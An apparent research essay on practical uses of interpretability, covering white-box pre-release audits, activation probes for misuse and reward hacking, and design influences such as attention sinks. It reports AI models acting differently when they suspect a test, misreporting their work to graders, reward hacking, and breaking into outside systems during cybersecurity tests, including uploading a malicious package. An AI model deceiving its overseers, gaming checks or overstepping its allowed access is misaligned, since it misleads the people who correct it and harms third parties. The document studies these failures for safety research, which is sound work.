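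The explanations also have weaknesses. A language model wrote the feature labels by summarising texts that activated each feature, so a label may be wrong. Tatsat and Shater set the most important features to zero and checked whether the probes' answers changed. This shows only what the probes rely on, and Tatsat and Shater leave for future work the question of what causes the agent to call a tool. They defined the risk levels using groups of keywords, so a dangerous action with a harmless name could get the wrong risk level.

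On 23 October 2026 the trade publication Risk.net released a podcast, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), in which the two Barclays analysts discussed their method for monitoring AI. The podcast presented the method to specialists who manage risk at banks, the people most likely to adopt it. Judging by the published work, the method is still a research prototype that the two analysts built from free tools. This is use well outside the interpretability field, but Barclays is not yet piloting the method or routinely monitoring its agents with it.

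Other finance researchers have begun to build on it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026), which appeared in November, cites the analysts' first paper and a study that used SAE features to predict whether companies' earnings would surprise investors.

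## Release audits and incident investigations at AI developers

Tatsat and Shater could test their monitor only on open-weight models. The companies that train the leading models can examine them before release, and since September 2025 Anthropic has published a good deal about what it found this way. Its reports are the best available evidence on whether white-box methods change anyone's judgement of a particular model.

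### Suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it in simulated situations where it could do harm, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. In one set of 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots because they tempt a model to misbehave, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no harmful action. But in more than 80% of them it said that it seemed to be in a test.

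This made the perfect score hard to interpret, since a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse when it suspects nothing. Researchers could ignore the responses in which the model mentioned a test, but this works only if it always mentions its suspicions. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* includes a white-box audit that tackles the problem. The company believed that nobody had published such an audit of a leading model before its release. The main steps were these:

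1. The researchers trained an SAE on a snapshot of the model from post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They used it to compare an early snapshot with the finished model. On the tests for misbehaviour, features for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety were among those that had grown most. On ordinary documents, little had changed.
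2. They chose 14 directions that might represent the model's suspicion. Ten were SAE features. The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". For each pair, they subtracted the activation at the last token of one prompt from the activation at the last token of the other.
3. They reran the tests 14 times, each time suppressing one direction at every token.
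4. As a control, they did the same with ten SAE features picked at random.

For the pair of prompts above, the direction $v$ and the changed activation $h'$ are

$$v = h_{\text{fictional}} - h_{\text{real}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $\alpha$ is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model produces garbled text. The researchers adjusted it by trial and error and excluded garbled responses.

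Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. The effect on its behaviour varied a lot between directions and between sets of tests:

| Test | Responses mentioning a test, unsteered | Harmful actions, unsteered | Harmful actions, most effective steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
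| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, most directions produced harmful actions in 1 to 5% of cases or in none. The random features produced none, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the harmful actions. This control fits the SAE features better than the prompt pairs, because all the SAE features had the same length, while the prompt-pair directions varied in length. The 8–9% figure is also the highest of 14 results, and picking the highest tends to exaggerate an effect.

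Two other explanations remain possible. A direction might represent both suspicion and something like ethical caution, so suppressing it would make the model less careful whether or not it suspected a test. Anthropic thinks this unlikely because the prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual for unsteered models that misbehave.

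Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. The tests also measured some improvement during training that had nothing to do with this recognition, since an earlier snapshot of the model misbehaved much more under the same steering. The steered model also mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to fool them.

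### What the finding changed

The problem was already visible in the transcripts, because the model kept mentioning tests. White-box methods added an estimate of how much the problem mattered, which reading the transcripts could not provide. They also gave some evidence about suspicion the model did not express. In the scenario with the incriminating files, the model's original response did not mention a test, yet suppressing a test-related direction changed its behavior.

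This evidence partly supports Nanda's remark that the pursuit of near-complete understanding had been basically useless here, since simple prompt pairs worked for steering. But the SAE comparison was one of two findings that led the researchers to focus on evaluation awareness. In longer automated audits, two directions increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and one of them was the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content.

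A decision that depended on this work is harder to find. The finding mainly reduced confidence in the tests, and the audit gave Anthropic little reason to hold the new model back. Claude Sonnet 4, its already released predecessor, took harmful actions in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the research sabotage tests. The new model would have been no worse even if its true rates were the highest ones measured under steering.

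It did affect later audits. The contents list of what appears to be the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 shows that Anthropic repeated the suppression experiments and used SAE features to follow up cases in which the model had left out concerning information. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that tests and real use seemed largely distinguishable in Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations, but that this had only modestly affected the model's behaviour so far. The first finding needs some caution because tests differ from real conversations in many ways, and the activations could reflect any of them.

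People outside the company soon picked up the steering experiments. Hua discussed them in *Tim Hua's Shortform* in the week of the release, and Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* described them for a general audience. Both could write about the experiments without access to the model, but they could not repeat them on it.

### Reading Claude Opus 4.6 with NLAs

Steering requires researchers to guess what to suppress. For the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also had NLAs, which need no such guess.

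An NLA starts as two copies of the model under investigation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues insert an activation into the first copy's prompt in place of a word, and this copy, the verbaliser, writes a description. The second copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description and tries to produce the same activation. The researchers then train the reconstructor to reduce its error, and reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to small errors. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

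$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt one and $\bar{h}$ is the average of all activations. If the original is (2, −1, 0.5), the average is (0, 0, 0) and the reconstructor produces (1, −0.5, 0.5), the squared error is 1.25, compared with 5.25 for guessing the average. The description therefore preserves 76% of the variation in this one case.

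The verbaliser initially writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries of ordinary text by Claude Opus 4.5. They asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be processing at that point in the text. This training brings the FVE to between 30 and 40%, and the reinforcement learning that follows roughly doubles it. The researchers admit that their instructions suggested to Opus 4.5 what kind of answer to give, so some of what an NLA writes may reflect what Claude expects a model to think.

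Three of the cases show what the descriptions added to the transcripts.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one transcript, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the right language early and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Of the audit's findings, this one most clearly led to action, and the training data confirmed it independently.

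In another case, researchers rigged a tool that Opus 4.6 had to use for arithmetic so that it returned 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported the part about the earlier calculation. The descriptions referred to deception only at the moment the model gave the answer, which the researchers took to mean that it had noticed the conflict but not planned to deceive anyone. The transcript already showed the behaviour, which a reader might call a lie, but the internal evidence affected how serious it looked.

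The third case comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026 as its most capable model. During training, the model had to write a script without using macros, which are shortcuts for repeated commands. It used one anyway and added a line saying that it had not. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model was thinking about whoever would grade the task and meant the line to mislead them. None of this appeared in its written reasoning. The false line is suspicious on its own, but it could also have been a careless mistake.

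Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried a simpler version on Opus 4.6. They asked it for an odd number but hinted in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. They then edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers would earn a penalty, converted the text back into an activation and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers much more often, which is good evidence that the description captured something it was using. But the behaviour was fragile, and the experiment did not seem to work on the version customers use.

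### Suspicion that the model did not express

The NLAs also let the researchers look for signs that a model suspected it was being tested but did not say so. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him. It wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

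To measure how common this was, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each token, and asked a model whether any description showed awareness of a test. The rate was above 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive behaviour while coding, 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations.

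These percentages are not the share of tests that Claude recognised. A response counts if just one of 50 descriptions mentions a test, so small errors add up. If each description had a 0.5% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 22% of responses would count:

$$1 - 0.995^{50} \approx 0.22$$

The low rate for real conversations shows that mistakes are not this common in ordinary text, though they could be more common in text that looks like an exam. The measure can also underestimate awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model openly expressed, partly because the 50 tokens often missed the few sentences where the model expressed it.

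Nobody can check directly what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. Steering the model towards thinking it was in a test raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering it away lowered the rate. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests, for example by turning a chemistry question in exam format into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, although some differences were small enough to be chance.

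These sensible checks make it likely that NLAs detect some unspoken suspicion, but they do not show that anyone needs an NLA for this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a linear probe, or asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test, might do the same job. Their reasons for preferring NLAs include that a deceptive model might not answer honestly, but a comparison of the methods would be more persuasive.

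### False statements and a low success rate

NLAs make false claims at a substantial rate, and more training does not reduce it. For example, an NLA given a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the NLAs' descriptions for themes and try to confirm anything important by another method.

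They could measure these errors only for claims about the text, which can be checked against the text itself. The error rate is unknown for claims about what the model was thinking, which are the ones an auditor cares about. This matters less when the NLA is used only to decide where to look, as with the Russian answers, than when the finding is itself a claim about the model's intentions, as in the Mythos Preview case.

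Anthropic also tested NLAs in an auditing exercise with a known answer. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed would score highly with a reward model, a system that rates answers during training. They gave it documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favouring chocolate in recipes, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and hide this. An AI agent had to find the motive behind the behaviour. Without access to the training data, agents with NLAs succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, and those without NLAs less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

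This partly answers Nanda and colleagues' objection that investigators could find the answer in earlier versions of the exercise by searching the suspicious documents. The NLA's own training text did not include those documents, although the NLA started as a copy of a model trained on them. Still, at least 85% of the attempts failed. NLAs did not help agents find significantly more of the odd behaviours, and an NLA trained on a later layer did not reveal the motive. The researchers had also broadened the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, a change for which they had a reasonable case but which favours tools like theirs.

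Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training, which included the invented study, did well without NLAs, and adding NLAs did not improve their results. Agents did worse when they could search all the training data, because they mostly looked in the later stages, and in that case NLAs improved their results. Developers have their own training data, so they can often try a search first, which takes fewer resources. NLAs would be most useful when the data contains no obvious cause or when nobody knows what to search for.

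The compute NLAs require also limits their use. Reinforcement learning for the Gemma 3 27B NLA took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Running an NLA on every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, and many transcripts that auditors care about are longer than that.

### The incidents that the audits missed

In 2026 Anthropic had to explain why Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

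In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that everything they could reach was simulated, and the company accepted that they believed this. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's statements. It now attributed the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing.

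The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. Most of the evidence about its reasoning came from black-box experiments:

- The researchers restarted the model from various points in the transcript and edited what it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
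- They showed separate copies of the model single results from the incident without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system.
- They asked the model follow-up questions. It was more willing to admit possible harm when they told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

The activations added less. Anthropic says they "weakly" suggest that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state warranted. They also weakly suggest that an unreleased research model in another incident rationalised evidence so that it could continue. Anthropic cites no interpretability evidence in its summary of the third incident, which involved Claude Opus 4.7. There was less to explain in that case because the model had written that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway.

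Anthropic would probably have reached the same conclusions without the interpretability work. The behavioural experiments alone showed that Mythos 5's stated reason for its actions did not fit how it responded to evidence. The investigators seem to have treated activations as one source among several, and they acknowledged that these contributed little.

The incidents also show a limit of release audits. Anthropic had assessed Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 in alignment. In later simulations based on the incidents, Mythos 5 was the worst of the models tested, taking severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs of one task, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was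 real and could not be solved within the permitted area. White-box methods have the same limit, because researchers can read only the activations a model produces in the situations they test.

Anthropic then added such an exercise to its tests, improved its monitoring and tightened the rules for its testing partners. In September, it also cited the disclosed incidents as a reason it was less certain in its assessment of its models' risks. These responses all make sense given the models' behavior, regardless of what their activations contained.

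One finding supports the argument that developers need more than transcripts. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. In principle, a monitor that reads activations would be harder to mislead. But the weak results from this investigation give little reason to think that current white-box methods would have caught the incident. Anthropic also found that the ordinary cybersecurity classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents.

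Outsiders can also study evaluation awareness without seeing activations. In November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2, the sister model of Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of attempts at a task that invited cheating, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. These results are quick and tentative and cover one task, but the added line changed Fable 5.2's behaviour more than steering changed Sonnet 4.5's.

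### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published less about using model internals to judge models. Its *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) divides the work into fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which investigators try to make a model misbehave. None of the headings mentions interpretability, but *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, which read a model's internals, as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring system, followed by a reviewing model and an investigating agent. The probes presumably help decide which activity gets a closer look.

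OpenAI has studied evaluation awareness through models' behavior rather than their internals. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what Anthropic had feared with Sonnet 4.5. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what a test was for. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its results, and telling it the wrong purpose made them worse.

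This may explain why peralice's one line had such a large effect, since it revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour. It also complicates the white-box work, because a direction for "this is a test" may matter less than what the model infers the testers want. Anthropic found that its 14 directions had quite different effects. Hsu and Arnesen reached their result by changing prompts and reading what models wrote. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use.

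The clearest decision OpenAI has described was also based on behaviour. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures it had observed into new tests. Supporters of interpretability would like to influence decisions like this, but OpenAI had ample reason to make this one from the model's actions alone.

Google DeepMind's best-documented investigation is still the one into Gemini 2.5 Pro and the shutdown script, which interpretability researchers solved without white-box methods. The company does use probes on Gemini's activations, but to detect harmful requests from users rather than to judge whether the model itself can be trusted.

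Anthropic stands out for its published white-box audits, but some of the difference may be in what the companies choose to publish. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could be using model internals in audits without describing it. Anthropic has more reason to report such work because its leadership has publicly committed to interpretability.

### When colleagues count as outside users

At Anthropic, the people who act on white-box findings often produced them themselves. For example, Lindsey's interpretability team started the steering work on Sonnet 4.5.

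Developers and outside users are harder to tell apart in the case of NLAs. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the method while he was in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which members of the company's alignment team had helped to set up. The resulting paper covers both the method and its use in auditing Opus 4.6. An alignment researcher who helped to develop NLAs is not an outside user. A colleague who had no part in that work would count as one, though a very close one, if they had a puzzling transcript and used an NLA's description to decide which training data to search. The published accounts seldom make clear who developed the method and who only used it.

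In the one clear case of a method passing between companies, Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 used logit diff amplification, which two researchers had published at Goodfire. The method exaggerates the differences between two versions of a model. If the older version gives a word a score of 1 and the newer version gives it 2, the amplified model might give it 3. Amplifying the changes since Claude Sonnet 4 made the new model mention tests more often and sooner, including in a scenario where it had not mentioned one before. The method compares the models' output scores without reading their activations, so its use is weak evidence for the value of reverse engineering. Anthropic was also an investor in Goodfire, though its auditors could have ignored the method if it had not been useful.

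In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from within. Goodfire is a separate firm, but The Information has reported talks about an acquisition or partnership, which makes its independence less certain.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, may provide a better test. It has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four cybersecurity incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. Its investigators did not develop Anthropic's methods and have no need to show that they work. However, Anthropic specifically mentions access to transcripts and employees, and METR would probably also need access to the models' activations to check the interpretability findings itself.

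## Monitoring deployed models and changing how models are trained

Developers audit a model a few times, and researchers interpret the results. A misuse monitor has to check every request without that help, quickly and at a price the developer will accept. Probes are the field's clearest success at this kind of monitoring. It is harder to tell whether interpretability also changes how developers build models, because a design can resemble a finding without being based on it.

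### Why a probe is cheap

A developer who wants to screen requests can train a second language model to classify them. The second model has to process the whole conversation from the beginning, which could double the cost if it is as capable as the model it protects. A probe reads activations that the protected model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates the cost of a probe that reads 4,096 numbers from each of 46 layers. Each number takes one multiplication and one addition:

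2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier with four billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations per token, more than 20,000 times as many.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both studied probes as a first check that sends doubtful cases to a classifier requiring more compute. The probe can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse requests itself. Sending 5.5% of requests to the second classifier can go unnoticed by customers, who would not tolerate that many refusals.

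Anthropic compared four systems for blocking requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

| System | Compute (oldest system = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 19 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 9 |
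| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5 |

The last two rows show what the probe saved. In the system with two classifiers, the small one checked everything and accounted for about 77% of the cost, or 21.4 of the 27.8 units. The larger one used the other 6.4 units on the roughly 10% of traffic it received. Replacing the small classifier with a probe reduces the 21.4 units to almost nothing. The probe also sends on only about 5.5% of traffic, so the cost of the larger classifier falls too:

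6.4 × (5.5 ÷ 10) ≈ 3.5

This matches the reported total, so the probe can explain essentially all of the eightfold saving between these two systems.

The paper's abstract reports a fortyfold reduction in compute, relative to the system in the table that uses the most. The probe accounts for a factor of about 14. The rest comes from Anthropic's earlier changes to the larger classifier, which had already cut its compute to about a third by updating it and running it more efficiently.

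An earlier paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reported that its classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. If the oldest system in the table added about as much, the system with the probe would add less than 1%. With a saving that large, a company might screen all of its traffic instead of only some of it.

### False alarms and missed attacks

In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the system with the probe refused 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means that the system scores requests but its scores don't affect the responses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* contrasts the result with a refusal rate of 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But the older figure was an increase in refusals, equal to about 19 more in 5,000 conversations. In the direct comparison above, the oldest system refused 0.073%, and two systems without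 probes refused less often than the one with a probe. Screening took much less compute with the probe, but there is no sign that the probe reduced false alarms.

The evidence on security is also weaker than the table suggests. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 queries. At the rate they found weaknesses in the earlier two-classifier system, they would have expected one or two. The final system was therefore probably not much worse than the earlier one, but one case is not enough to show that it was better.

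A more informative test used about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attempts. The probe did almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two together did better than either alone. Their mistakes also overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, which suggests that the activations gave the system some information the classifiers had missed. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is another reason to have a second check.

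Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied monitors that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to screen because legitimate security work looks very similar. They summarised each monitor's performance in one weighted error rate. A false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack, so a rate of 2% does not mean that the monitor gets 2% of requests wrong.

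| Monitor | Weighted error |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt | 2.21% |
| The probe chosen for further tests | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a prompt | 3.71% |
| Simple linear probe | 6.18% |

In the researchers' tests, the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models. Two of the three language models were more accurate, although the researchers at one point describe their probes as better. The chosen probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of short, ordinary requests, compared with 0.3% for Flash. Both missed 8.58% of short attacks.

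Here too, the combination had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone when the probe handled the clear cases and sent about 8% of requests to Flash. A setting that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also did better than Flash. However, the margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped. All these figures come from test sets, so the probes Google runs in Gemini may do better or worse.

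The chosen probe outperformed the simple one because it combined the scores of many tokens in better ways, especially in long prompts. The researchers tried several designs and kept those that worked, so the improvement drew little on the study of circuits.

OpenAI uses activation probes too, in the internal monitoring it described in October 2026.

Probes come close to meeting the test that users keep preferring a method to a simpler tool. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each compared probes with ordinary classifiers on a real task and found the probes worth having, though neither concluded that a probe could replace the classifier. Both papers are less than a year old, and the people who made the comparisons work for the companies that would use the results.

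### Probes for reward hacking

Misuse probes are used to detect bad requests from users. Goodfire has applied the same method to bad behaviour by the model itself, specifically reward hacking, where a model scores well on a task without doing what the developer wanted, for example by copying the answer key. Reward hacking is a particular problem during training, because rewarding it teaches the model to do it more.

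Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports tests of Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three sets of tasks for AI agents. The models hacked the reward in 50 to 96% of attempts. These rates depend on a broad definition of reward hacking, which seems to include reasoning about hidden tests and reciting a memorised solution after being told to solve the problem independently. Counting only deliberate sabotage of a test would presumably give a much lower figure.

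The researchers wrote simple code examples with and without cheating and took the difference between the average activations for the two groups. The resulting direction was active when the models hacked rewards. To find out what it represented, they searched for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. This is decent evidence that the direction represents something like gaming a measure. It does not establish the title's claim that the models "know" they are cheating, since a model can represent an idea without applying it to its own conduct.

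Goodfire says its probes catch cases that a language model reading the chain of thought misses, and that they work well on data they weren't trained on. It suggests that developers could pause a training run when a probe fires, or use the alarms to find and fix impossible tasks that encourage cheating. Both would be direct uses of interpretability in training, but Goodfire was still researching whether such measures reduce reward hacking. It also sells the kind of tool it is recommending, so reported results from a developer that used the probes on its own training runs would be stronger evidence.

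### Induction heads and the search for faster models

Hardly any model design begins with an interpretability paper, and respondents to the 2024 survey of language processing researchers rated interpretability least important for engineering large language models. The best counterexample comes from research on alternatives to the transformer, the architecture behind most language models.

A transformer uses attention to compare each token with every earlier one. The computation this takes grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as much. State space models avoid this by reading the text in order and updating a memory of fixed size. In 2022 they were good at tasks such as generating audio but worse than transformers at language.

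In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues wanted to know what these models lacked. They started from Anthropic's research on induction heads, the components that continue repeated patterns. Catherine Olsson and colleagues had argued that these heads explain most of a transformer's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Fu and colleagues therefore tested small models on two artificial tasks. One was to recall which token had followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. The other, associative recall, was to remember several pairs, so that after "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" the right answer is 2.

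The existing state space models did badly. From their failures, the researchers inferred that the models could not reliably remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens from different places. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both:

$$\text{output} = Q \odot \text{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\text{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three versions of the input, $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers item by item, and each SSM is a small memory. This is how the layer can solve the example:

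1. When it reads "2", the shift memory still holds the previous token, "a".
2. Multiplying the two lets "2" into the diagonal memory, because it came straight after "a". The other values do not get in.
3. The diagonal memory keeps "2" for the rest of the sequence.
4. When "a" appears again, the multiplication by $Q$ lets "2" out as the answer.

A full layer does this for many keys in parallel. The researchers tested two-layer models on the artificial tasks and models with about 125 million parameters on web text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

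| Model | Recall after a marker | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

In this case the finding drove the design. Fu and colleagues say the tasks motivated the layer, which then removed most of the gap on real text. They were mostly at Stanford University and wanted faster language models, so they count as outside users. The case is also a partial answer to Hendrycks and Hiscott, because the designers used research on a mechanism to identify which small task to fix.

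The answer is only partial. The designers borrowed a task from the research but did not copy the circuit, and they credit associative recall to separate work. The tasks were also an imperfect guide to real language, since S4D did better than Gated State Spaces on both but worse on web text. Fu and colleagues highlight a hybrid of H3 with two attention layers, which beat the transformer with a perplexity of 19.6. But Gated State Spaces with two attention layers reached 19.8, so most of the hybrid's success probably came from adding attention.

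The influence lasted. Tri Dao, one of the two lead authors, went on to co-create Mamba, the architecture that Orgad and colleagues list among interpretability's successes. Associative recall also remains a standard test, though a designer can now use it without having read anything about induction heads. *HiPPO Zoo* (2026) uses it to evaluate a state space model that stores its pairs explicitly, and notes that similar behaviour emerges only implicitly in Mamba.

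### Attention sinks

The history of attention sinks shows how hard it can be to tell who influenced whom. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues were trying to make chatbots handle very long conversations. A transformer stores numbers for every token it has read, and they eventually outgrow the computer's memory. The obvious remedy is to keep only the numbers for the most recent tokens.

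*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) describes how keeping only the latest tokens in memory failed badly. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a long book with the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, but 5.40 with the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020. The researchers found that the model's attention in most layers concentrated on the first tokens, whatever these were. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks raised the perplexity only to 5.60, so the tokens' position mattered far more than their meaning.

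The researchers attribute this to softmax, the function that turns attention scores into shares. The shares must add up to 1, so a component has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first tokens can receive this attention because every later token can attend to them. Once the researchers understood this, they could fix the problem simply by keeping the first four tokens in memory permanently. Models could then process texts of four million tokens without retraining, up to 22 times faster than with the only workable alternative.

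Looking inside the model clearly led to this fix, but engineers trying to solve a memory problem did the looking and found the sinks themselves. They mention that researchers who compress models had noticed something similar, and that one remedy had already been proposed. This is a success for the field's approach, under the broad technical meaning of mechanistic interpretability, but not an example of outsiders using one of the field's results.

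OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a related feature in two open-weight models. Each attention head has an extra learned number, $b$, in its softmax. In simplified form, the share of attention that token $i$ receives is

$$a_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{e^{b} + \sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

where $x_i$ is the token's score. Suppose there are two tokens, both irrelevant, with scores of −3. Ordinary softmax has no $e^b$ and gives each of them half of the attention. With $b = 0$, each gets about 4.5%, and the other 91% goes nowhere. The head can therefore ignore everything, and it no longer needs the first tokens as a dumping ground.

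OpenAI compares this to attention sinks and to "off-by-one attention", which is the formula with $b$ fixed at 0. So the designers knew about the research, and models that anyone can download contain a component similar to those it describes. But OpenAI does not say in the model card whether the research inspired the change or was cited after the change was found to work. Xiao and colleagues had tested the off-by-one version in small models, where it did not remove the need for the first tokens. Adding a learned sink token to the start of every training text worked better. OpenAI's version differs from both, so someone probably did further experiments.

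The wider literature also suggests that use came before explanation. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies and finds that researchers began exploiting the sinks in 2023, turned to explaining them in 2024 and moved on to designing models without them in 2025. According to the review, the recent designs build on the explanations. That is plausible, since a component's unwanted behavior is easier to remove after learning what purpose it serves. Several members of the review team work on language models at the Chinese company Meituan, so at least some developers are following this research.

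### Personas

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere tried to control a model's character using persona vectors, which are directions in its activations that represent traits such as flattery, malice or a tendency to make things up. They computed each vector by comparing the activations for answers with and without the trait. During fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, they used the vectors to flag training examples likely to strengthen a trait and to steer the model towards the trait while it trained.

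The second idea works by reducing how much training changes the model's weights. If the training data rewards malicious answers, the weights normally change in ways that make the model more malicious. They change less if researchers add a direction that produces malice during training. The researchers then remove the direction, which leaves the model less malicious than it would otherwise have been. The method relies directly on the interpretability finding, because it consists of adding the direction. However, the experiments used two small open-weight models, and the Anthropic researchers who helped develop the method were not outside users.

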